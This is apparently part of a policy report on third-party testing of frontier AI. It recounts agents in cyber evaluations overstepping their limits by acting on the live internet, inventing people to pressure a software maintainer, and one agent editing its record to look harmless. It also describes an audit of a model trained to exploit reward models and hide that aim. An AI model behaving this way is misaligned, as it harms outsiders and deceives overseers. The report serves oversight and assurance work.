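### The same problem at the AI Security Institute

AISI had its own incident in the same week that Anthropic discovered Irregular had lost control of its tests, so leaving the tests to AISI is not an obvious remedy.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber range. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found that the actions caused no harm, but acknowledged that people's vigilance only narrowly prevented it in several cases.

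AISI deliberately gave the agents this internet connection so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Some of its prompts were faulty and led the agent to treat the task as impossible without going outside its scope.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 must have been the model in the other nine of the ten runs where these actions occurred. That is 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may be smaller than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

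Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs, while AISI found an unsanctioned action in one run in 12. These rates are not a fair comparison of the two testers, because Anthropic's total includes many exercises that gave Claude little reason to go online, and AISI counted failed attempts. Still, AISI's rate was strikingly high when the internet connection was open and the task was very hard.

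AISI's results also weaken one of Anthropic's reassurances. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because it had told Claude that there was no internet access. AISI's agents, by contrast, had internet access by design. AISI cannot yet say when the agents realised they were dealing with real people, but one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it.

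AISI was better than Irregular at noticing the behaviour. Its security team saw unusual traffic three days after it began, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. By 4 August, AISI had also published the number of actions, the models involved and its own mistakes. But it was slower than Irregular to tell the developers. OpenAI heard from AISI six days after the discovery, and from Irregular two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular.

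The comparison suggests that containment is a problem for anyone who tests these models, public or private. The differences are in detection and openness, where AISI had two advantages unrelated to technical skill. It controlled the whole test, and it had no paying clients whose announcements it had to wait for.

### What a competent tester needs

*Verified isolation* means checking from inside a test network, before every run, that it is closed. A sentence in the prompt does not replace this check. The tester also has to repeat the check after any change, and search again for real companies with the same name as the test's target, since people register new websites all the time. When a test needs the internet, the tester can allow only the sites the agent requires. AISI already used controls of this kind in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Willison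 was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network restrictions. AISI had isolated them from its own systems, which protected AISI but not anyone outside.

*Live monitoring* means watching a test as it happens. Irregular argues that this is hard because a model that is supposed to attack produces logs full of attacks, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Reading a sample of logs afterwards would probably miss the incidents, since at a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 random logs would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, and at that rate 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

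The argument about logs is less convincing when the network is supposed to be closed. A monitor doesn't need to distinguish good attacks from bad ones there, because any connection to the outside is a fault. Globes reports that experts quoted by CNBC also thought monitoring could have caught the connection in time to stop the tests.

*Authority to stop a run* matters because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and stopping for a false alarm could make it miss the deadline. A contract could protect the tester's fee if it stops for a safety reason, and could also let the developer stop the test. OpenAI said in August that it would review its stop conditions, isolation, monitoring and escalation with outside testers. In the US, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta how it authorises reduced safeguards during a test.

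A tester also needs an agreed procedure for reporting incidents, with deadlines for telling the developer, the victims and the authorities. If the tester needs each client's permission before warning the others, a fault in a shared environment will stay hidden for longer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed common reporting standards, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*.

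*Insurance* matters because the victims have no contract with anybody involved, and a small testing firm might not be able to pay for investigating the break-in, replacing credentials and repairing systems. None of the companies has said publicly who is paying for this work or whether any insurance covers it.

### What British schemes check

| What the tester needs | Nearest existing British check | What it leaves out |
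|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | Certification against ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, which includes separating test systems from live ones | It mainly protects the certified company's own information |
| Live monitoring | The same certificate, which includes monitoring for unusual activity | Whether anybody watches an AI agent during a run |
| Authority to stop | UKAS accreditation of laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, which covers halting faulty work | No accredited method for frontier cyber tests appears to exist |
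| Incident reporting | Data protection law, which requires organisations to report many personal-data breaches within 72 hours | Incidents that involve no personal data, and warnings to other developers |
| Insurance | ISO/IEC 17020, which requires inspection bodies to have insurance or reserves | It is a standard for inspectors, and a testing firm need not hold it |

Britain also vets penetration testers. CREST, an industry body, accredits firms, and the NCSC approves companies to test government systems under its CHECK scheme. Both schemes are sensible places to look for people with the right habits, but they were designed for human testers working on the systems of a client who has agreed to the test. A human tester who comes across an unfamiliar company's website can phone the client and ask about it, whereas an AI agent may attack it within seconds, in one of several thousand simultaneous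 runs.

No British scheme appears to certify that a firm can contain an AI agent. UKAS could probably accredit such a scheme long before anyone agrees how to measure dangerous capabilities. An assessor could try to reach an outside address from a test machine, trigger an alarm and time how long staff take to stop the run. These checks have clearer answers than whether a model is too dangerous to release.

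### Liability under the Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is the main British law against hacking. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3, with a maximum of ten years, covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about whether they will.

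Ordinary penetration testing is legal because the owner of the system consents, but the companies that Irregular's tests reached had not consented. The model cannot commit the offence, so a prosecutor would have to look at what the tester's staff knew and intended.

If a British firm made Irregular's mistake, a conviction under section 1 would be unlikely. Its staff intended the agent to break into a computer, and the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. But they believed that the agent could reach only their own computers, so they did not know that any access was unauthorised. A conviction becomes more likely once somebody sees that the agent is inside a real company and lets it continue.

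A firm that deliberately gives an agent internet access, as AISI did, faces more legal risk, although it does not want the agent to attack outsiders. After the summer of 2026, it could hardly claim that it had not considered this possibility, and a prosecutor might argue that it had deliberately avoided finding out whether an attack was happening. The firm would have a reasonable defence, because knowing that an attack might happen is different from knowing that one is happening, but testers would not want to rely on it.

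The law could also matter more when an agent alters a system than when it only looks around. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* a source's claim that Meta's model changed the company's internal systems, which section 3 could cover. A British tester could face prosecution even if the victim's computers were abroad, because the Act applies when the person responsible is in the UK. Victims could also sue for negligence, and the firm's honest belief that its network was closed would help it less if it had never checked. *The Record* found no public sign of whether police or regulators had opened investigations.

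Security researchers have argued for years that the Act is too broad because it has no defence for someone who gains access in the public interest. CyberUp, a campaign supported by security companies, wants courts to consider the researcher's intent and competence, whether the actions were proportionate, and whether the benefits outweighed the harm. Peers tried to add a defence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, but the government resisted. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report weaknesses and meet certain safeguards.

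Even if Parliament adopts such a defence, it may do little for AI testers. A firm whose agent escapes by accident probably lacks the knowledge required for an offence, and one that knowingly lets the agent continue is not doing the sort of research Jarvis described. The defence could help afterwards, though, if a tester finds that its agent has been inside a stranger's system and wants to check what the agent changed. Doing that without the owner's permission would also be unauthorised access.

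## A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective, and the access auditors need

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on how much an auditor's access matters. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages through an interface and read its replies, and it failed.

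### How the researchers hid the aim

The model's hidden objective was to exploit faults in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents that described about fifty such faults. One was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these faults and trained it not to admit this when asked.

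The finished model also exploited faults that the researchers had left out of the second stage. Memorised tricks would not have covered those faults, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. A user would have seen only small oddities, such as chocolate in a savoury dish. To succeed, a team had to notice these oddities and explain them.

Each team had three days. The successful teams' methods included:

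- *Searching the training data.* A team that noticed a strange habit could look for documents that mentioned it.
- *Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings. The teams used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can label. Features that became active when the model behaved oddly could point a team towards reward models.
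- *Behavioural attacks.* These are prompts designed to make a model give itself away. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to keep the secret only in its own replies.

Auditors do not need the weights or training data to make the model write the user's side of a conversation, but ordinary commercial interfaces usually do not allow it. A developer could therefore help auditors considerably by allowing it, without giving them the whole model.

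### What one planted aim can show

The experiment shows that auditors with deep access can find a hidden objective within three days. It is much weaker evidence about how much access matters. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with only an interface. The teams also differed in members and skills.

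The researchers probably made the aim easier to find by teaching it through documents, which put a written description of it in the training data. An aim that a model developed by accident, through millions of small rewards, might leave nothing so easy to search for. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor would have to decide when to stop looking without knowing that.

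The experiment used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it does not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one. A better design would give several teams at each level of access a mixture of normal and altered models, without telling them how many were altered. It would cost more, but regulators would learn both how many hidden objectives auditors miss and how many they report that don't exist.

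Other research supports the conclusion that access matters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews work done mostly on open models and concludes that white-box methods can uncover dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour that questions alone miss. Black-box methods have proved particularly unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. As of January 2026, however, no external evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model, so the evidence for it comes from open models and developers' own experiments.

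### What testers ask for

The AI Security Institute published a list in 2024 of what independent evaluators need from a developer, based on its first year of testing:

- a helpful-only version of the model, as well as the version that the developer plans to release
- the ability to turn the safeguards on and off
- fine-tuning, which means giving the model extra training on a chosen task
- regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during the tests
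- enough time to test, check the results and report before release

Discussions with the developer's staff are easy to overlook, but the staff know which prompts and tools get the best performance from their model, and a tester who has to rediscover this may run out of time. AISI also wanted the developer's internal results so that it could calibrate its own.

AISI saves time by writing its test plan and a draft of its report before it receives the model. It was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version that resembles the final model. This would ease the time pressure before a release, but nobody has established how similar the two versions have to be.

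AISI's list does not include weights or training data. It is a reasonable minimum for dangerous capabilities and safeguards, which AISI was mainly writing about. But a tester who received everything on it would still have less access than the three teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's model.

Charnock and colleagues define *access levels* by the tester's access to the model, information about it and time. At AL1, the tester has black-box access, including a helpful-only version, earlier checkpoints, the model's raw reasoning and the ability to switch off filters. AL2 adds *grey-box* access, which gives a limited view of the model's workings and lets the tester fine-tune it. AL3 adds white-box access and detailed information about the training data and the developer's own tests. AISI's 2024 list is mostly AL1, but its request for fine-tuning belongs to AL2.

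One of the additions at AL2 is log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 5,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only about an 18% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester could detect this in a single attempt, provided the answer is short enough for the tester to know which words to look for.

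Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. They match the code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They accept that other readings are possible and that they could see only what companies had made public. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

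Developers have struggled to meet even AL1's time requirement. The code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time does not always make up for shallow access, since a backdoor may stay hidden however many questions a tester asks, and testers with deep access still need time to analyse what it reveals. AISI's deepest round of testing takes several weeks, so 20 working days would probably be only just enough.

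### Access by type of risk

The table combines AISI's list with the access levels. Matching risks to levels is this author's interpretation, because Charnock and colleagues match levels mainly to how much a model's capabilities have advanced.

| Risk | Access that matters most | Level | Why less may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning, and information about dangerous material in the training data | AL2 | A refusal can hide knowledge, and extra training may restore abilities that the developer tried to remove |
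| Cyberattacks | A helpful-only version, filters off, generous usage limits, fine-tuning | AL1 to prove an ability, AL2 to estimate its limit | One success proves the ability, but failure may be due to poor elicitation |
| Weak safeguards | The release version, with the filters' responses to each request | AL2 | The tester cannot otherwise tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request |
| Agents that cross their limits | Raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints, the agent's instructions and tools, incident records | AL1, plus records of internal use | The worst behaviour may occur in models that the developer never releases |
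| Hidden aims | The model's internal activity and its training data | AL3 | The model may behave normally in every test that the auditor thinks of |

Developers have already given government testers some AL2 access. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies gave AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores and details of known weaknesses. A private assurer would need the same material to do the same job, and would have to persuade the developer that it could keep that material safe.

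### What different audits let a reader conclude

Readers of an audit also need to know how far to trust it, so Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. Charnock's similarly abbreviated access levels (ALs) describe the access a tester receives. A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

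| Level | Typical work and rough cost | What a reader could conclude | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system; $300,000 to $600,000 | The auditor's tests found no sign of a particular danger | Most of what the company says about itself, including that its practice matches its documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of testing, interviews and records; about $1 million or more | The auditor repeated some of the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rules | That the samples were representative and the company was not actively deceiving the auditor |
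| AAL-3, high | Several years with white-box access and continuous monitoring; several million dollars a year | The company has not hidden a major training run | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including checks of hardware; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it has tried to cheat | That nobody has found an unknown way round the checks |

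The cost estimates are rough. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, though the last two would depend on heavy investment. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

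METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to AAL-1. The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack used some of the evidence expected at AAL-2, such as internal records and staff interviews, but it was too short and too narrow to reach that level.

AAL-2, the recommended near-term goal, leaves a gap in detecting hidden objectives. Its auditors would have grey-box access and only parts of the training data, whereas the three successful teams in Anthropic's experiment could examine all of the model's weights and training data. AAL-2 auditors would have months instead of three days, which would help them notice strange behaviour, but they might still fail to find its cause.

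Assurance levels are more useful for judging what an audit leaves out. Brundage and colleagues call one common mistake *portfolio blindness*, in which the auditor examines a company's best-behaved product and readers assume the rest are similar. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a perfect audit of the company's public models would have missed them. Another mistake is *configuration drift*, in which an auditor tests a model with one set of tools and filters and the company later changes them, perhaps within a week. Auditors at AAL-2 would check that the audited model is the one in use, partly by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

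The organisational part of AAL-1 consists of reading documents and interviewing staff, and a British certifier already does similar work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional services firms could work with specialist testers, under a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. In Britain, an accountancy firm could lead an audit and hire Apollo Research to test for deception. This would spread the scarce expertise over more audits, but the developer would have to trust two organisations with its secrets.

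### Why developers limit access

The most serious worry is theft of the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes the weights very valuable. Theft would also be a safety problem, because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

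Smaller leaks also matter, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack, and an honest one who works for several developers could unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Developers also need staff to supervise auditors' access, often just before a release.

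*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to sort these risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their *access-risk matrix* rates how much each kind of access would help somebody do harm. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows part of the matrix.

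| Kind of access | Stealing the model | Copying the developer's methods | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
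| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access overall, because somebody could plant a backdoor or remove safety training. This is a good reason to let evaluators fine-tune only a separate copy, which the developer deletes afterwards. Evaluators could learn what extra training does to the model without affecting the version that customers use.

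The ratings in the matrix are the experts' judgments. The matrix does not estimate how likely an evaluator is to do any of these things, or subtract the risks that would exist without evaluator access. Any customer can question a released model and look for ways round its safeguards, so an evaluator with ordinary access adds little risk. The extra risk comes mainly from access to unreleased and helpful-only models.

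Few of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite involved outside evaluators. The closest case is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on a file-sharing network. The model could leak this way because Meta had given out copies, which an auditor working on the developer's own servers would not have.

The paper concentrates on malicious people and human mistakes, and mostly leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself. The incidents in Irregular's tests showed that this is a serious omission. A developer deciding whether to give a tester a helpful-only model now also has to consider whether the tester can contain it. The omission is understandable because the paper dates from May 2026, before the companies disclosed the incidents. Google funded the work, but the risks the paper left out are just as awkward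 for developers as the ones it covered.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' view. To repeat a developer's test properly, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and every detail of the procedure, from the prompts to the scoring rules. Some of that may be secret, and some tests may depend on software that the developer cannot share securely. Repeating everything would also take a lot of time and computing power.

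The Forum therefore recommends matching the depth of an assessment to the risk. A limited check may be enough for a model that is far from a dangerous threshold, with more intensive testing as it gets closer. This is sensible in principle, but the developer usually decides how close the model is from its own tests. If those tests understate the model's abilities, the developer will also order too little outside testing, just when it would be most useful.

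### Limiting the risk without refusing access

Developers can give more access to testers who need it and can keep it secure. OpenAI already runs a similar programme for customers, vetting cyber security researchers before giving them more permissive models. For evaluators, Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins, and passwords that expire automatically when the work ends. British firms could meet most of these conditions without advances in AI testing, because security consultants and government contractors already work this way.

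The developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run only approved kinds of analysis on them. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the developer lets at most one gigabyte of data leave the system each day. A thief could take 2% of the model in 20 working days, and copying all of it would take about four years of working days. This limit would not protect secrets that fit on a page, such as a training method or a way round a safeguard. For these, the developer has to rely on contracts and the auditor's honesty.

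Auditors can read documents and conduct interviews at the developer's offices, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see a competitor's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give their own side an advantage. An audit firm could similarly keep staff who see one developer's training methods away from work for that developer's rivals. This would be difficult for Apollo or METR because each has so few staff.

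Security measures can also make a test less reliable. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review each session, which would help catch a thief. But a developer that reads the logs learns the test questions and could train its next model to do well on them. AISI has asked for guarantees that developers will not log its tests. Brundage and colleagues likewise want testing environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the auditor.

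### How a secure enclave works

A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and lets outsiders verify what is running inside. Anthropic has described related technology as a way to protect its model weights and to show that users' data stays private.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, to protect private conversations with a model. In an evaluation, an enclave would have to keep two secrets at once. The steps would be roughly as follows:

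1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may reveal, such as an overall score.
2. A cloud computer starts the enclave and loads the program.
3. The chip produces a signed statement that it is genuine, is running in its protected mode and has loaded that program. This is called *attestation*. Each party checks the statement before sending anything.
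4. Each party agrees a secret key with the enclave. The cloud operator cannot read the keys.
5. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
6. The enclave decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
7. The enclave releases only the agreed result and erases the rest.

The evaluator tests the model without ever having its weights or showing the developer the questions. If somebody secretly changed the program to copy the questions, the attestation in step 3 would no longer match, and the evaluator would refuse to send them.

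OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small pilot of this method with staff from AISI and Anthropic, using H100 enclaves and PySyft, OpenMined's software for analysing data that its owner does not want to hand over. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own models, and AISI hosted a set of biology questions. The pilot showed that the parts could work together, but because anyone could already download the stand-in, it did not show whether Anthropic would put Claude into an enclave it did not control.

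A later pilot came closer to that. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations of Gemini, in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, also took part.

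Google supplied both the model and the cloud service that protected the questions. An evaluator who distrusts Google would want to know how much the attestation depends on trusting Google and how much on trusting the chip maker. An enclave run by a third company would be more convincing. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, which could specify who may run the enclave.

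There are also practical difficulties. Charnock and colleagues report that all parties have to be online at the same time and that the tools need to become more efficient for very large models. Hurel and colleagues include among the risks to computing infrastructure "side-channel" attacks, in which somebody infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

An enclave would probably not have satisfied the White House when it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, because a British tester could learn what a model can do from a score alone.

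Enclaves suit tests written in advance, such as a list of biology questions with a marking scheme. They are harder to use for elicitation, because a tester needs to read a model's failed attempts to improve the next one, and those attempts may contain something the developer wants to protect. The teams in Anthropic's experiment had a similar problem because they did not know what they were looking for. Inside an enclave, they could not have submitted a program to search the training data for chocolate until they had noticed the chocolate, and Anthropic would have had to approve that program and every later one.

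## Inspect, the grants and a private evaluation market

An evaluator who uses a secure enclave still needs a program to question the model and mark its answers. AISI offers one, called Inspect, for free. AISI has also published a guide to the rest of its testing system and helped fund outside researchers. Together, these measures might make it easier for private firms to start testing frontier models.

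### How an Inspect evaluation runs

AISI released Inspect in spring 2024 for anyone to use or change. A test in Inspect has up to four main parts. The table uses an invented test of whether a model can break into practice computers.

| Part | What it does | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the tasks and any correct answers | 40 hacking exercises, each with a hidden flag |
| Solver or agent | Controls how the model works on a task, from a single reply to a long series of actions | The model runs commands, reads the results and tries again, up to 2 million tokens |
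| Sandbox | Provides an isolated computer for the model's commands | A fresh practice network for each attempt |
| Scorer | Marks the result | Checks whether the model submitted the right flag |

The tester chooses a model and a number of attempts at each exercise, say ten. For each attempt, Inspect starts a sandbox and sends the model its instructions. If the model issues a command to scan the network, Inspect runs the scan inside the sandbox and returns the output. This continues until the model submits a flag or uses up its tokens. The scorer then checks the flag, and Inspect closes the sandbox. After 400 attempts the tester has a success rate and a log of every command and reply.

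The parts are separate, so the tester can change one and keep the rest, for example by running the same exercises on another company's model or on the same model with better tools. If a program cannot mark the answers, as with a long explanation of a laboratory technique, a second language model can score them using a marking scheme.

The tester still has to read the log, because the scorer cannot detect cheating. AISI has since released two more free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help people search long transcripts and follow what an agent did.

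AISI also started a shared library, Inspect Evals, in November 2024 with dozens of ready-made tests. AISI says it now has more than 200, covering coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and tasks for agents. A new firm could run one straight away and compare its score with published results to check its setup.

Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features, including secure sandboxes for agents, that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, which other governments' institutes also use. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code.

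Shared software makes it easier for one tester to repeat another's work. But a fault in Inspect could affect AISI, METR and Apollo at the same time, so agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than if each had written its own program.

### The Engineering Playbook

On 18 June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the equipment that a testing organisation needs around Inspect. It has five layers:

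- *Evaluate* is the testing framework itself.
- *Isolate* covers running tests safely, with containment that matches the risk.
- *Connect* manages requests to model developers, keeps records of them and controls spending.
- *Run* gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- *Scale* provides supercomputer capacity for the largest open-weight models.

AISI links to the code where it is public and suggests that organisations could use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI".

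Isolation is probably the hardest layer to copy, because it depends on judgement as well as software. Five weeks after AISI published the Playbook, agents in one of its cyber tests began to act against real people, partly because AISI had misjudged how much containment the test needed. A firm that installed all of AISI's software could still make the same mistake.

Sandboxes can also leak information to the model inside them. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, its engineers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This would be a serious problem for an assurer that tested rival developers' models on one platform, since each model might learn something about the other clients.

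### Where AISI's money goes

AISI runs or helps to fund four schemes for outsiders.

| Scheme | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bounty, from November 2024 | Not stated in AISI's summary | New tests for dangerous capabilities, and better agent software for running them |
| Systemic Safety Grants, from October 2024 | Up to £200,000 each, with 20 recipients | Making society more resilient to AI |
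| Challenge Fund | Not stated in AISI's invitation to apply | Research that includes AI's risks to society |
| Alignment Project | 60 projects by February 2026, with total funding of £27 million | Alignment research |

Only the bounty was aimed directly at what evaluation firms sell. AISI does not appear to publish how its grants are split between firms and universities. The Systemic Safety Grants were open to industry as well as academics and charities, but even if evaluation firms had won all 20 grants, they would have received at most £4 million.

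The Alignment Project's £27 million is more than twice the size of the government's £11 million Innovation Fund for assurance. The money comes from a coalition of funders, not from AISI alone. The average is £450,000 per project if the first 60 projects receive all of it, though AISI may be keeping some for later rounds. Some of this research could lead to better alignment evaluations that firms could sell. But a research grant does not give a firm a client who will pay for the same test next year.

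AISI has also worked with private testers. In 2024 it paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating AI research and how to test whether AI can do it. SpecterOps helped to build AISI's cyber ranges. In early 2026 AISI and Irregular together studied how token budgets affect the results of cyber tests. AISI did not hire the firm in any of these cases to test a new frontier model in its place. A regular contract for such testing would probably do more to create a private market than any of the grants, because the firm could rely on it to hire staff.

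### What free tools do not supply

Free software lowers the cost of starting a firm. If two engineers, each paid £150,000 a year, would need six months to build a basic version of Inspect, downloading it saves £150,000. A ten-person team at Apollo's advertised rates would cost £1 million to £2 million a year in salaries, so the saving would cover only about one or two months of the team's pay.

People who learn Inspect at AISI can also start work at a private tester without learning a new system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think British firms would have a distinct advantage, because they could work with the team that develops Inspect and hire people who already know it. The advantage is probably small, since METR, which is American, knows Inspect as well as anyone. Former AISI staff would be more valuable to a British firm than the software, but AI developers want to hire them too.

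Inspect does not give testers secret tests or privileged access to models. A tester can connect it to any model on sale, but will see only what other customers see unless the developer agrees to more. The benchmarks in Inspect Evals are public, so a developer may train its next model on text that contains the questions and answers, even by accident.

Suppose a public test of dangerous biological knowledge has 200 questions, and a model could answer half of them without having seen them before. If it memorised the answers to 60 questions during training, it will get those right and half of the remaining 140, scoring 65% instead of 50%. The leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A leaked test of behaviour is likely to make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned how to behave in that particular test.

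Firms therefore need their own expert-written questions and have to replace them when they leak or become too easy. Free software does little to reduce that cost. AISI could help by keeping a bank of unpublished tests and running them for firms it trusts, without revealing the questions.

A firm also needs customers, which may now be easier to find. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes independent evaluation as a quiet part of the industry until August. Then Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI endorsed the idea and said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors. But the report names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the groups the developers are turning to, and a new British firm would have the same software as these groups without their track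 record.

That month, OpenAI also dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

### Practice that assurers could be judged against

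A buyer who cannot judge a testing firm's work needs an agreed description of good work. One appeared on 23 July 2026, when AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is written for third-party evaluators.

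Under the guidance, a tester first writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure, then chooses existing benchmarks that measure it. The tester next experiments with prompts and settings, does small trial runs to catch mistakes, completes the full run, and reads the transcripts carefully, especially those of failures. Many of these practices leave evidence that an outside assessor could check.

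| Practice | What an assessor could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another | Which questions were in each set |
| Compare a language model's marking with human marking | Both sets of marks for the same answers |
| Keep full logs, with the model's version and settings | The log behind any published score |
| Ask each question several times and report the uncertainty | The number of attempts and the interval |
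| Compare early results with the developer's published scores | The tester's explanation of any large difference |

The last check matters because the company that hosts a model may run a compressed or faulty version of it. A tester who did not notice would underestimate the model.

The Network says that failing to separate the questions used to adjust a test from those used for the final result is one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, using 70% to 80% to adjust the test, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a tester might have 25 left. If the model gets 15 of them right, the score is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 79%. With 250 questions left and the same score, the interval is about 54% to 66%. The Network accepts that the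 absolute number of questions matters more than how they are split. A small firm with 100 secret questions would have to choose between good elicitation and a precise result.

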